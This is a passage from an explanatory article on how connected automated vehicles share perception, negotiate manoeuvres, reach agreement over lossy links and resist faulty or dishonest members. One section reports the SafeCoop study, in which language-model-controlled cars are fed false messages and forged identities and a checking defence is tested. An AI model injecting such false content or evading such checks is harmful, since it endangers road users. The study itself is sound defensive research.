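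Vehicles also need a way to cancel an agreed plan. SAE's standard mentions cancellation but leaves the details to implementers, so Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, designed a procedure in which the car that requested the manoeuvre sends a cancellation every tenth of a second until the other car goes back to announcing its own plans. In simulation, this halved the time cars spent on failed attempts.

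The cancellation partly meets Levesque and colleagues' requirements for joint commitment, since a car that gives up informs its partner. But the requesting car cancels when it no longer gains from changing lanes, so the plan lasts only while it serves that car's own interest.

### Direct radio and the mobile network

Two families of radio can carry these messages. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) uses IEEE 802.11p, a standard related to Wi-Fi, to send messages directly between vehicles. Cellular V2X (C-V2X) comes from mobile phone standards and has two modes. In the direct mode, vehicles choose their own transmission slots and need no base station. The other mode sends messages through the mobile network.

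The difference between direct links and links through the network therefore matters more than which family supplies the direct link. A direct message makes one short hop, but it reaches only nearby vehicles, which all compete for the same channel. A message through the network can reach cars far away or behind a hill, but it needs mobile coverage and makes more hops. Qu and colleagues consider direct links essential for quick cooperation and see the network as a way to extend coverage and collect training data. At the ramp, Car 1 would use a direct link to negotiate with Car 3, while a warning about a closed lane ten kilometres ahead could come through the network.

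Neither family creates a shared picture. Hu and colleagues treat both as ways to carry messages, and rely on other parts of the system to combine those messages and keep the result up to date.

### Bandwidth and time at the ramp

Suppose each of the five cars reports ten objects. With Lusvarghi and colleagues' settings, every car sends

199 + 329 + (121 + 10 × 52) = 1,169 bytes

every tenth of a second, or about 94 kilobits per second. Five cars send 468 kilobits per second. A roadside unit that reports ten objects of its own adds 51, for a total of about 0.52 megabits per second.

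For *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) put commercial C-V2X radios on three cars and a roadside unit and recorded 24 scenes, including four at motorway ramps. Dividing the data sent by the delivery times gives rates of about 0.6 to 2.2 megabits per second. These rates suggest that the ramp's messages would fit, though narrowly at the lowest rate. A motorway with 150 such cars per kilometre would need 14 megabits per second.

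The time budget starts with sensing through planning, which took an average of 89 milliseconds in Qu and colleagues' measurements, including the radio link. In the worst case, a car might also wait 100 milliseconds for its next transmission. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* allows 500 milliseconds for negotiation. After that, Car 3 has to open the gap.

In Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' cancellation study, the car that makes room brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed. It falls 1 metre behind where it would otherwise have been in the first second, and 2 metres further behind each second after that. Dropping back by a car's length of 4.5 metres therefore takes 2.75 seconds.

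| Step | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing to planning, with shared objects | 0.09 s | 2.7 m |
| Wait for the next transmission, at worst | 0.10 s | 3 m |
| Negotiation, at most | 0.50 s | 15 m |
| Car 3 drops back by 4.5 m | 2.75 s | 82.5 m |
| Total | 3.44 s | 103 m |

Car 3 could only just meet Car 1's request to drop back by a car's length within four seconds. If negotiation took one second, the limit in the cancellation study, the total would be 3.94 seconds, leaving almost no time for the brakes to respond.

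Moving the cars takes most of the time, so a faster radio would hardly shorten the merge. Delay matters more for whether the cars' pictures agree. After 0.19 seconds, the sum of the first two steps, a car travelling at 30 m/s is 5.7 metres from its reported position, more than its own length. But if the message includes the car's speed and the time of measurement, the receiver can project the position forward. If the sender has been braking at *a* since the measurement, the remaining error after a delay *τ* is about ½*aτ*². That comes to 4 centimetres for gentle braking at 2 m/s² and 14 centimetres for an emergency stop at 8 m/s². Cars that receive messages at different moments can therefore hold nearly the same picture if they project the reported positions forward to the same time.

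### Raw data, features or objects

CooperDrive shares lists of objects, which leave out most of what the sensors recorded. Engineers distinguish three ways of combining data from several vehicles, based on how much the data is processed before it is combined.

**Early fusion** combines raw data, such as lidar scans or camera images. It preserves the most detail and can reveal an object that no single car could recognise.

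**Intermediate fusion** combines features, the compressed numerical descriptions that a neural network computes on the way to recognising objects.

**Late fusion** combines finished lists of objects. It needs the least data, but it cannot recover an object that every car missed.

Late fusion limits what the group can find out. Cars 2 and 5 could identify the debris in the earlier example only by combining their evidence. With late fusion, each car discards its own weak evidence before sending anything, so the debris might go unnoticed.

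Raw data are too large for current V2X links, according to *SimBEV2X* (2026), and features are often too large as well. Qu and colleagues report that several feature-sharing methods need over 660 megabits per second, while their own method, which shares lists of objects, needs 0.09 megabits per second.

Wu and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy on their road recordings. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system finds objects, and counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Single cars scored between 0.18 and 0.24. A feature-sharing method called V2VNet, with help from two other cars and the roadside unit, scored 0.75 when the network was assumed to be unlimited. But it had to send 30 megabytes for each frame, which took 107 seconds over the real radios, long enough for a car at 30 m/s to travel more than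 three kilometres. With that delay, its score fell to 0.23.

CoSDH, which selects the most useful regions and mixes features with objects, did much better. It sent about 0.18 megabytes per frame and scored 0.61 over the real radios, compared with 0.73 on an unlimited network. Cooperation therefore helped even under real radio conditions. But delivery took 0.3 seconds with one partner and 0.9 seconds with three, which Wu and colleagues consider too slow for safety-critical reactions.

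Lists of objects arrive sooner, but they don't always improve detection. *mmCooper* (2025) compared methods on road recordings from two cars, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and small errors in position and heading. Average precision was 43.5% without cooperation, 49.2% with a basic form of intermediate fusion, and 39.9% with late fusion, in which the cars share lists of objects. Late fusion probably scored lowest because slightly misplaced boxes counted as mistakes.

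This is consistent with the benefit that Qu and colleagues found. A planner may only need to know that a van is coming, even if the van's box is half a metre out of place, and their system gives priority to a car's own sensors for anything in view. However, *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) documents collisions caused by delayed data and by errors in vehicles' estimated positions.

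Older work shows why engineers still pursue sharing raw data. In *V2X-Seq* (2023), combining raw lidar data from a car and a roadside unit raised tracking accuracy from 39.3% to 51.3%, even with a 0.2-second delay. Sharing objects instead needed only 3.3 kilobytes per second.

Features are also a problem for cars from different makers. According to *SimBEV2X*, intermediate fusion assumes that every vehicle extracts features with the same network, and its accuracy drops sharply when they use different ones. At the ramp, Car 1 could use features from Car 4, which has the same maker, but probably not from Car 3, the car it needs to negotiate with. Lists of objects avoid this problem because they don't depend on the sender's sensors or software.

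Vehicles can also save bandwidth by sending only what matters to the receivers. In an example from Lusvarghi and colleagues, a car at a junction detects six objects but reports only the two that are approaching, because the other four are leaving and cannot affect anyone's driving. In their simulations, selecting objects this way let the network support up to 4.1 times as many vehicles in dense traffic.

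The selection saves bandwidth by assuming that the cars already have the agreement they are trying to reach. A car leaves out an object if another car has reported it, on the assumption that its neighbours received the report too. If one of them didn't, its picture will lack the object and no car will send it again.

### Where the shared picture is held

Hu and colleagues describe four ways to arrange the computing. In all of them, each car keeps an onboard fallback for safety-critical functions, so it can still drive if it loses its link. The effect on the shared picture depends on the arrangement.

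With **onboard computing**, each car processes its own data and whatever it receives directly from others, so the five cars at the ramp each have their own version of the picture. If Car 3's radio fails, its version goes out of date while the other four cars keep exchanging updates.

With **peer-assisted computing**, cars lend each other processing power. Car 5 might combine lidar data for Car 3, so Car 5 computes part of Car 3's picture. If Car 5 takes an exit, Car 3 must find another helper or manage with less processing power.

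In **edge-assisted computing**, a roadside unit or a nearby server combines the data and sends back the result. This is the most direct way to get a single picture, but if the unit fails, all five cars lose that picture at once. Each car would then have only its own sensors and the last update, which soon becomes useless.

**Vehicle-edge-cloud computing** spreads the work over cars, roadside equipment and remote data centres. The cloud suits slow jobs such as training models, so losing it for a minute might not affect the merge. Losing the roadside link would still cut the cars off from any shared picture stored there.

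The shared plan can be made in a different place from the shared picture. In one design that Hu and colleagues review, a roadside computer decides the order in which cars merge, and each car plans its own path. At the ramp, the computer would decide that Car 1 goes ahead of Car 3, and the cars would work out how. Another design divides a single joint calculation among the cars. The evidence for both designs comes only from particular scenarios. Existing deployments mostly use roadside computers to combine sensor data and take over processing from cars. How to keep a lasting shared picture at the roadside and use it to plan for several vehicles remains an open problem.

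### From a shared picture to a shared plan

Hu and colleagues' name for the goal of this work is a shared world model, a predictive picture of the road that vehicles and roadside units keep aligned and use for planning. It might be a merged map of features, a graph of objects and their relations, or even a description in words. Their survey covers about 400 publications and applies three criteria:

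- **Aligned state.** The system maintains an explicit representation that the vehicles share or keep in agreement. Matching objects from different cars' lists is a weaker form.
- **Aligned intent and plans.** The system explicitly models, communicates or negotiates future behaviour, goals, roles or planned actions.
- **Coordinated action.** The shared state or the modelled intent directly changes the vehicles' paths or controls. A forecast that no planner uses is at most a weaker form.

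Plain status broadcasts meet none of the three criteria. Car 3 can use Car 1's position to improve its own picture, but that picture may still differ from Car 4's. The message contains no plan and doesn't determine what Car 3 does. A status message that included ETSI's optional future path would come closer to meeting the second criterion.

Most systems for combining sensor data meet only the criterion of aligned state. Some newer systems also meet the criterion of coordinated action because they turn data from several vehicles directly into driving decisions, but their vehicles usually don't exchange intentions explicitly. Several systems in which language models negotiate meet all three criteria at least partly.

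The credit is for what a system is built to do, not how reliably it does it. Hu and colleagues found that most of the evidence comes from simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests. Offline tests can mislead because they compare a planned path with a recording, in which traffic cannot react. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that these tests cannot capture benefits such as braking in time for a hidden pedestrian reported by a roadside unit. It therefore uses closed-loop simulation, where each decision changes what happens next.

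Closed-loop tests also show that stronger cooperative perception did not always improve planning. *CoVLM-Bench* (2026) cites this result from the MDrive benchmark, and Hu and colleagues add that negotiation in MDrive could make driving worse in dense traffic. MDrive controls at most eight connected cars in a scene. *CoSel*, published in November 2026, still relied on MDrive and another simulated benchmark, and ran each method only once.

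In the first of the two studies with real vehicles, Wu and colleagues recorded three cars on real roads, but the shared data didn't affect how the cars drove. In the second, by Qu and colleagues, the shared data did affect the driving, but only two cars took part and they made no joint plan.

If the five cars did have a shared world model that met all three criteria, they would pass the first agency test, which requires a single representation. Each car would plan with the same picture or with versions kept in agreement. They would also pass part of the third test, because a change in the picture would change their movements.

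They could still fail the second test, which requires one goal. Cars 1 and 3 might agree exactly on where every vehicle is and what each intends to do, and still compete for the same gap. Even rivals can satisfy the criterion for aligned intent by negotiating compatible plans. A better shared picture might even help Car 3 keep Car 1 out, because Car 3 could predict more accurately when Car 1 would try to merge.

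The criteria also don't cover robustness, the fourth test. Hu and colleagues recommend that future studies report how old the shared state is, how often updates miss their deadline, and how long recovery takes after a roadside computer fails. These measurements would show whether the shared picture survives a disturbance, but not whether the cars keep pursuing a common goal. The onboard fallback is a sensible safety measure, but it makes a common goal harder to maintain because a car that switches to it plans alone. If the roadside unit holds both the picture and the plan, one fault could leave all five cars planning separately.

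## Can vehicles agree when messages are lost, late or false?

Cars 1 and 3 could have the same information about the ramp and still fail to agree on a plan. Car 1 needs confirmation that Car 3 has accepted its request, and Car 3 needs confirmation that Car 1 has received the acceptance. Any confirmation can get lost, and some messages may be false.

### Why no number of confirmations is enough

Computer scientists call this difficulty the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn". It arrives, but A doesn't know that, so General B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived,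 and B knows that A won't attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that the generals can never attack, even on a night when every message gets through. The proof counts the messages delivered before the attack:

1. If no message arrives, B doesn't know about the plan, so a joint attack is impossible.
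2. Suppose that *k* messages are never enough but that *k* + 1 are.
3. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. A correct plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does. The other general must therefore attack even if the last message gets lost.
5. So the last message makes no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough. This contradicts step 2.

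The generals lack common knowledge of the attack. A group has common knowledge of a fact if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If *E*φ means that everyone in the group knows φ, common knowledge *C*φ is the infinite conjunction

*C*φ = *E*φ ∧ *EE*φ ∧ *EEE*φ ∧ …

Here, a car "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with what the car has received and recorded. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. When Car 1's request arrives, Car 3 knows about the proposed merge. When the acceptance arrives, Car 1 knows that Car 3 knows. The confirmation adds one more level, but infinitely many remain.

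The higher levels can matter in practice. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each realizes that the other would have said yes the first time if they had seen a clean forehead. Without the announcement, they could not have worked this out, because neither knew that the other knew there was any mud.

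Halpern and Moses also prove more generally that if any message may fail to arrive, communication cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without messages. Letting the second general attack at some later time doesn't help either. But given suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive, the generals can have a plan under which the second will very probably attack.

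Even if delivery is guaranteed, uncertainty about the delay can prevent two machines from reaching common knowledge. Suppose every message between them takes either no time or a time ε, and doesn't include its sending time. The sender must wait ε before it knows that the receiver has the message, and each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the machines never reach it. A common clock solves this problem. If the message includes its sending time and always arrives within ε, both machines have common knowledge of it once ε has passed. Cars can get a common clock from satellite positioning, but radio doesn't guarantee delivery.

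This is a problem for Levesque and colleagues' joint persistent goal, which requires mutual belief, the counterpart of common knowledge for beliefs. If Car 3 abandons the merge, no finite exchange of messages guarantees that the cars will mutually believe the merge is off.

Still, strict common knowledge is probably too much to ask of any agents who act together, since people can do things like paint a house together without it. Halpern and Moses point out that people can't attain it for new facts either, because nobody can be sure exactly when each listener has understood an announcement.

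The coordinated attack problem affects group agency less, because List's conditions don't require the members to know anything about each other's knowledge. When several processors draw their knowledge from one shared memory, all the levels of group knowledge coincide. A roadside unit that holds both the picture of the traffic and the plan could therefore avoid the problem internally, but it would still have to get its instructions to the cars.

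### Deadlines and defaults

Lost messages usually do less harm in a merge than in a battle, because a car that acts alone usually loses little. In the lane-change design by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, the merging car changes lanes only once the other car has opened a large enough gap and the move is safe. If Car 3's acceptance gets lost and Car 3 drops back too early, it loses a few metres, and Car 1 can detect the gap with its own sensors.

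Deadlines keep the cars from waiting forever. In this design, Car 1 repeats its request every tenth of a second for up to one second, then goes back to announcing its own plans. Car 3 does the same if it has accepted but receives no confirmation in time. Once the manoeuvre starts, another deadline ends it three seconds after its intended finish. The whole attempt can last at most eight seconds.

Repetition makes failure unlikely as long as losses are independent. If a fraction λ of messages gets lost and the sender repeats a message every 0.1 seconds until a timeout *T*, *AutoMCM* gives the chance that every attempt fails as

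λ<sup>*T*/0.1</sup>.

If each message has an independent 20% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten sent within a one-second timeout is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. In a test with two vehicles and a one-second timeout, delays rose sharply only when losses reached 60%. With no time to repeat messages, delays rose sharply at 10%.

But a lorry between two cars could block all ten attempts. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) therefore assumes that communication can become unreliable without notice and stay that way for any finite time. Under that assumption, no fixed number of repeats is guaranteed to get a message through, so the cars need a plan for when messages stop.

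Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone (2014), in *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures*, designed a protocol around such a plan. Vehicles with synchronised clocks divide time into short rounds:

1. In each round, every vehicle broadcasts its data and the highest level of cooperation it can support. It also relays what it has received from the others.
2. A vehicle that has received data from everyone by the end of the round applies a fixed rule. For example, it adopts the lowest level that anyone reported.
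3. A vehicle that has missed something switches to a default, such as driving on its own sensors, and announces this in the next round.
4. Any vehicle that receives the announcement switches to the default too. So does any vehicle that receives nothing from the vehicle that switched.

Under step 4, vehicles treat silence as a warning, so a lost announcement has the same effect as one that arrives. As a result, vehicles can operate at different levels for at most one round after communication fails.

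The protocol from Morales-Ponce and colleagues limits how long vehicles disagree, but it doesn't solve the generals' problem, since they will still sometimes disagree. The researchers cite a proof that any procedure with *r* rounds for reaching a single decision over unreliable links has, in the worst case, at least a 1/(*r* + 1) chance of ending in disagreement. With ten rounds, that minimum is about 9%.

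In simulations of two to eight vehicles, about one message in seven was lost. With four or more vehicles and rounds of at least 0.26 seconds, all the vehicles agreed on the highest level of cooperation more than 98% of the time. Larger groups did better than small ones because more vehicles could relay a missing message. Longer rounds give vehicles time to repeat messages more often, but any disagreement can also last longer. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 7.8 metres in 0.26 seconds, and the gap to the car in front has to allow for that.

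In a platoon, vehicles follow each other closely in a line under coordinated automatic control. Suppose the middle vehicle in a platoon of three loses contact with the other two. Without the protocol, it changes to its cautious mode while the rear vehicle, which has not detected the problem, keeps its short gap. With the protocol, all three start to open their gaps within about one round. If the leader has to brake hard before then, the danger remains. Morales-Ponce and colleagues say that every application that relies on communication has this weakness.

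The cars can have common knowledge of a default rule for what each will do if messages fail. Halpern and Moses describe how a community can have common knowledge without any announcement, as licensed drivers do about the meaning of a red light. Engineers can create common knowledge of the default by installing it in every car before it enters traffic, though this doesn't give the cars common knowledge of whether a particular message arrived.

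How well the network does on the agency tests depends heavily on its default. If each car goes back to driving alone, the network stays safe by giving up its goal, so it fails the fourth test, robustness. A default that kept part of the joint plan, such as a merging order the cars had already fixed, would do better but be riskier, because each car would be following an old plan without knowing whether the others still were.

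### Agreeing on a number

Vehicles sometimes have to agree on a quantity, such as a common speed. Suppose Cars 2, 3 and 4, still in a line after the merge, propose 20, 24 and 28 m/s. In averaging consensus, each car repeatedly replaces its proposal with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' proposals. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) sets out a general theory of such methods, including the effects of failed links and delays.

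Let each car receive messages only from the car directly ahead and the car directly behind. It gives each neighbour a weight of 1/3 and keeps the remaining weight for its own value. After one round, the speeds are:

- Car 2: (2/3 × 20) + (1/3 × 24) = 21.33 m/s
- Car 3: (1/3 × 20) + (1/3 × 24) + (1/3 × 28) = 24 m/s
- Car 4: (1/3 × 24) + (2/3 × 28) = 26.67 m/s

The average is still 24 m/s, and each end car's error has fallen to two-thirds of its initial value, from 4 to 2.67 m/s. After *k* rounds the error is 4 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>. It is 0.104 m/s after nine rounds and 0.069 m/s after ten, so the cars agree to within 0.1 m/s in ten rounds. At ten messages a second, this takes one second.

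The method slows down badly in a longer line. With ten cars and the same weights, the most persistent error shrinks each round only by the factor

1 − (2/3)(1 − cos(π/10)) ≈ 0.967.

This error is a gradual change in speed from one end of the line to the other. Neighbouring cars have nearly the same value, so each round corrects very little. Reducing the error forty-fold, as the three cars did, takes 112 rounds, or 11.2 seconds. At 24 m/s, the cars would travel about 270 metres in that time.

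Better weights speed up agreement somewhat. *Fastest Distributed Consensus on Path Network* (Jafarizadeh, 2010) showed that the best possible factor for a line of *n* members is cos(π/*n*), which the cars can reach by giving each neighbour a weight of 1/2. For ten cars the factor is 0.951, and the same reduction takes 74 rounds, or 7.4 seconds. The length of the line matters more, since doubling the number of cars roughly quadruples the time. If all ten cars could receive each other's messages directly, each could compute the exact average after one round.

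Lost messages can change the result as well as delay it. Suppose Car 3's first message to Car 2 is lost, and Car 2 gives the missing weight to its own value. Car 2 stays at 20 m/s while the other two update as before. The cars' average is now 23.56 m/s, which differs from the average of their original proposals, and they will converge on it even if every later message arrives.

Domínguez-García, Hadjicostis and Vaidya (2011), in *Distributed Algorithms for Consensus and Coordination*, found a remedy that needs no acknowledgements. Each member broadcasts a running total of everything it has sent so far. If a receiver misses one total, it can recover the missing amount from the next one. Each member also runs a second copy of the calculation that starts from 1 instead of its proposal, and divides the first result by the second. They proved that this ratio converges to the true average with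 probability 1 when links fail at random.

The average may not be the right value to agree on. If Car 2 proposed 20 m/s because its brakes are weak, 24 m/s could be dangerous, and the group should adopt the lowest proposal. Morales-Ponce and colleagues use a similar rule, in which vehicles adopt the lowest level of cooperation that any of them can support. The lowest value is also quicker to find than the average. It passes from one end of a ten-car line to the other in nine rounds, or 0.9 seconds.

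### When majority votes contradict each other

Many decisions depend on several linked judgements. Further along the motorway, Cars 2, 3 and 4 must decide together whether to move into the left lane. They share the rule that they should move left if and only if their own lane is blocked and the left lane is clear. Each car judges both conditions from its own sensors.

| | Our lane is blocked | The left lane is clear | Move left |
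|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Car 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each car's judgements are consistent, but the majority judgements contradict one another. Most cars accept that the lane is blocked, and most accept that the left lane is clear, but most reject the move that follows from these two claims. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Pettit relies on this kind of contradiction when he argues that a group may have to adopt a judgement most of its members reject.

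List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of judgements from each member, give every member equal influence, and decide each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. If the questions include two claims and their conjunction, no such rule always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

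In the table, exactly one car accepts each of these claims: "move left", "our lane is not blocked" and "the left lane is not clear". A rule that counts all cars equally and treats all questions alike must give the same verdict on all three, and either verdict leads to a contradiction. If it accepts them, the group moves left even though its own lane is open and the left lane is occupied. If it rejects them, the group judges that its lane is blocked and the left lane is clear, but refuses to move.

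A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. In premise-based voting, the cars vote only on the two facts, and the results determine the decision. Here the group moves left, although two of the three cars would have stayed in lane. If Car 3 is right that there is a motorcycle in the left lane, the majority has outvoted the only car that detected it. Premise-based voting also rewards misreporting. Car 3 cannot win the vote on the left lane, but it could stop the group from moving left by falsely reporting that the current lane is open.

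Another way to avoid inconsistent group judgements is to let a leader decide, such as the front car or the roadside unit. The leader's judgements are consistent, so the group's are too. But the group loses whatever the other cars have detected unless the leader takes their reports into account. If Car 2 leads, the group moves left based on the evidence of a car that has missed the motorcycle. The group also needs a replacement if the leader fails.

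Weighting by evidence keeps more of the information. Suppose Cars 2 and 4 each have weak evidence that the left lane is clear, with odds of 3 to 2 in favour, while Car 3's radar puts the odds at 99 to 1 against. If the evidence is independent and the lane was equally likely to be clear or occupied beforehand, the combined odds are

(3/2) × (3/2) × (1/99) ≈ 0.023.

The chance that the lane is clear is therefore about 2%, although two of the three cars reported it clear. The group can then base its decision on this estimate and stay in lane. But the cars have to measure their confidence on the same scale, which is hard to ensure across makers. Two cars with identical sensors may also make the same mistake, so the group counts one error twice. And a car can gain influence by overstating its confidence.

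Of these options, premise-based voting gives the clearest case of a judgement that belongs to the group, because nobody could predict "move left" by tallying the cars' own conclusions. A weighted decision can also differ from the majority's. Either way, the agreed plan is not binding, so Car 3 could stay where it is, and for safety it should.

### Faulty and dishonest members

So far we have assumed that the cars report what their sensors and planners actually produced. One faulty car can disrupt all the others. If a fault makes Car 2 repeat "20 m/s" in every round of averaging, the other cars drift to 20 m/s, however many there are. If any car can veto a lane change by reporting an obstacle, one broken sensor can keep the whole group in its lane.

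Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty member may behave in any way, including telling different members different things. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group can guarantee agreement despite *f* such members only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members in total. This limit holds even when every message arrives on time.

Three cars are too few to tolerate one faulty member. Suppose Car 2 tells Car 3 to slow down, but Car 4 reports that Car 2 told it to keep its speed. Either Car 2 gave two different instructions or Car 4 is misreporting, and Car 3 cannot tell which. A report from a fourth car can break the tie. The five cars at the ramp could therefore tolerate one faulty member, but tolerating two would require seven cars.

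Digital signatures change this result. The sender uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate from the region's authority confirms that the key belongs to an approved device. If Car 2 signs two conflicting instructions, Car 4 can forward its copy to Car 3, which then has proof that Car 2 is at fault. If nobody can forge signatures, the honest members can agree however many others are faulty.

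Signatures can also prevent a car from denying a request it made. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar et al., 2022) discusses a proposal to sign every request between autonomous systems for this purpose. Car 1 could then not deny that it had asked Car 3 to drop back. Signing requires extra processing and storage, and it reduces privacy somewhat.

A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) warns that a compromised vehicle with valid credentials can keep sending plausible false data indefinitely. A car with a badly calibrated sensor will also sign its incorrect readings. Agreement doesn't show that a report is true either, because if Car 2 sends the same false report to all the other cars, they can all agree on it and be wrong.

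The requirement for 3*f* + 1 members also assumes that the cars know how many members there are. In a Sybil attack, one sender pretends to be several vehicles, which can make a false report appear to have majority support. If one attacker can appear as any number of cars, the requirement offers no protection. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* treats Sybil attacks as a demonstrated threat on real vehicle radio channels.

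Cars might also have reasons to lie. Frasheri and colleagues model two kinds of group. In one, the members work for a single organisation and share a goal. In the other, which they illustrate with self-driving cars in traffic, the members come from different organisations, their goals may conflict, and they may lie when it benefits them. A shared goal would therefore remove one motive for sending false messages, but faults and outside attackers could still cause them.

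### Checking what messages say

Credentials cannot prove that a message is true, so receivers also need misbehaviour detection, which examines the message's content. A car can check whether a reported movement is physically possible and consistent with the sender's earlier messages. It can also compare the report with its own sensor data and with messages from other cars.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) trains a detector to do this by trial and error. It uses VeReMi, a public collection of labelled vehicle messages, and covers five kinds of misbehaviour: a fixed false position, a constant offset from the true position, random positions, random speeds, and deliberate delay. These need different checks. Random positions produce impossible jumps, but a constant offset can still produce a smooth path, so the receiver may need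 its own sensors to notice it. A delayed message contains values that were correct when the sender measured them.

Sorting messages correctly is only part of the task, because the car's response determines what happens on the road. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) provides a simulation framework and a dataset that trace false information from the message to the receiving car's decision, its speed and any collision. The dataset covers status, hazard and collective perception messages, so it concerns false reports about the road more than broken agreements between cars.

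Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*, tested both false messages and a defence in a driving simulator. Four connected cars drove through 32 difficult scenarios, each controlled by a language model that could process images. The cars described the scene, nearby objects and their own intentions to each other in ordinary language, and added their position, speed and heading. The defence ran three checks on each sender:

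- A "firewall" looked for harmful content or signs of malicious intent.
- A consistency check compared the sender's description with what the receiving car could see, after translating phrases such as "on the left" into the receiver's point of view.
- A consensus check compared the sender with the other cars, with the receiver, and with its own previous messages.

Each check gave a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores for greater suspicion. The receiver ignored any sender whose average was above 2.5. The comparison with other cars is vulnerable to forged identities, so Gao and colleagues added the direct comparison with the receiver.

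The table gives the driving scores, which combine progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other errors.

| Messages | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.9 | – |
| None (each car drives alone) | 34.7 | – |
| Some or all missing | 39.6 | Not tested |
| Late or repeated | 42.3 | 46.3 |
| False content | 30.3 | 51.3 |
| False content and forged identities | 35.1 | 52.6 |

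Cooperation helped a great deal when the messages were accurate. When the messages were false and the cars had no defence, they completed only 43% of their routes, compared with 56% for cars driving alone, although their collision figures were lower. When messages were missing, the cars got slightly further than they would have alone, but their figure for collisions with other vehicles rose from 1.04 to 1.49. This is a good reason for the cars to have a default for lost messages, instead of carrying on with whatever arrives.

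The defence recovered most of the loss from false content, although it made many detection errors. Gao and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which falls when a system misses bad senders or accuses good ones. The score was 67% for false content with forged identities but only 33% for late or repeated messages, whose content looks normal. They tried six language models from 2025, and with forged identities the score ranged from 7% to 75% depending on the model.

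The defence can also undermine the shared picture it protects. Each car decides for itself which senders to ignore, so Car 3 might reject Car 5's report while Car 4 relies on it. The two cars would then plan with different pictures, and the group would fail the first agency test. To avoid this, the cars would have to agree on whom to trust, but lost and false messages can disrupt that agreement too.

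The defence is also slow. Its checks took 0.98 seconds with the main model, while Gao and colleagues put the requirement for real-time use at 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. When identities were forged, the defence took an average of 1.7 seconds to first identify a bad sender, and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 51 metres in that time. Hu and colleagues also find that coordination by such models still lacks verifiable real-time safety guarantees in open traffic. The simulator in *SafeCoop* paused until every model had produced its output, so the driving scores don't include the effect of waiting for the checks.

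## How do vehicles move as a group?

Once a group of cars has a plan for which goes where, the cars must carry it out at speed, with brakes of different strength and among drivers who are not part of the plan. Engineers have worked longest on three cases: a line of vehicles on a motorway, a merge and a junction. They have also tried to smooth the flow of traffic by controlling a few cars scattered through it.

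### How a platoon keeps its gaps

After the merge, suppose Cars 2, 3 and 4 form a platoon with Car 2 in front. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Car 3 asks to join behind Car 2, and Car 2 accepts.
2. Car 3 closes up. Shortening the gap from 1.5 seconds to 0.6 seconds at 30 m/s means gaining 27 metres, which takes 13.5 seconds if Car 3 drives 2 m/s faster than Car 2.
3. Car 3 switches to the platoon's control law, and Car 4 joins behind it in the same way.
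4. Each follower measures the gap and the difference in speed with its own radar, and receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio.
5. To leave, a car widens its gap, changes lane and drives alone again. The car behind it closes the space.

In step 4, a simple control law for car *n* is

*a*<sub>n</sub> = *k*<sub>g</sub>(*g*<sub>n</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub> − *hv*<sub>n</sub>) + *k*<sub>v</sub>(*v*<sub>n−1</sub> − *v*<sub>n</sub>) + *k*<sub>a</sub>*a*<sub>n−1</sub>.

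Here *a* is acceleration, *v* is speed and *g*<sub>n</sub> is the distance to the car ahead, car *n* − 1. The desired distance is a small standstill gap *g*<sub>0</sub> plus the time gap *h* multiplied by the car's speed. The first term corrects errors in the distance, the second corrects differences in speed, and the three constants *k* set how strongly the car responds.

Adaptive cruise control, which many new cars have, uses only the first two terms and needs no radio. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds the third, which uses the acceleration of the car ahead, sent by radio. If Car 2 brakes at 3 m/s², after a tenth of a second its speed has fallen by only 0.3 m/s and the gap to Car 3 has shrunk by 1.5 centimetres. Car 3's radar can hardly detect such small changes, but Car 2 can transmit its deceleration of 3 m/s² at once.

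### String stability

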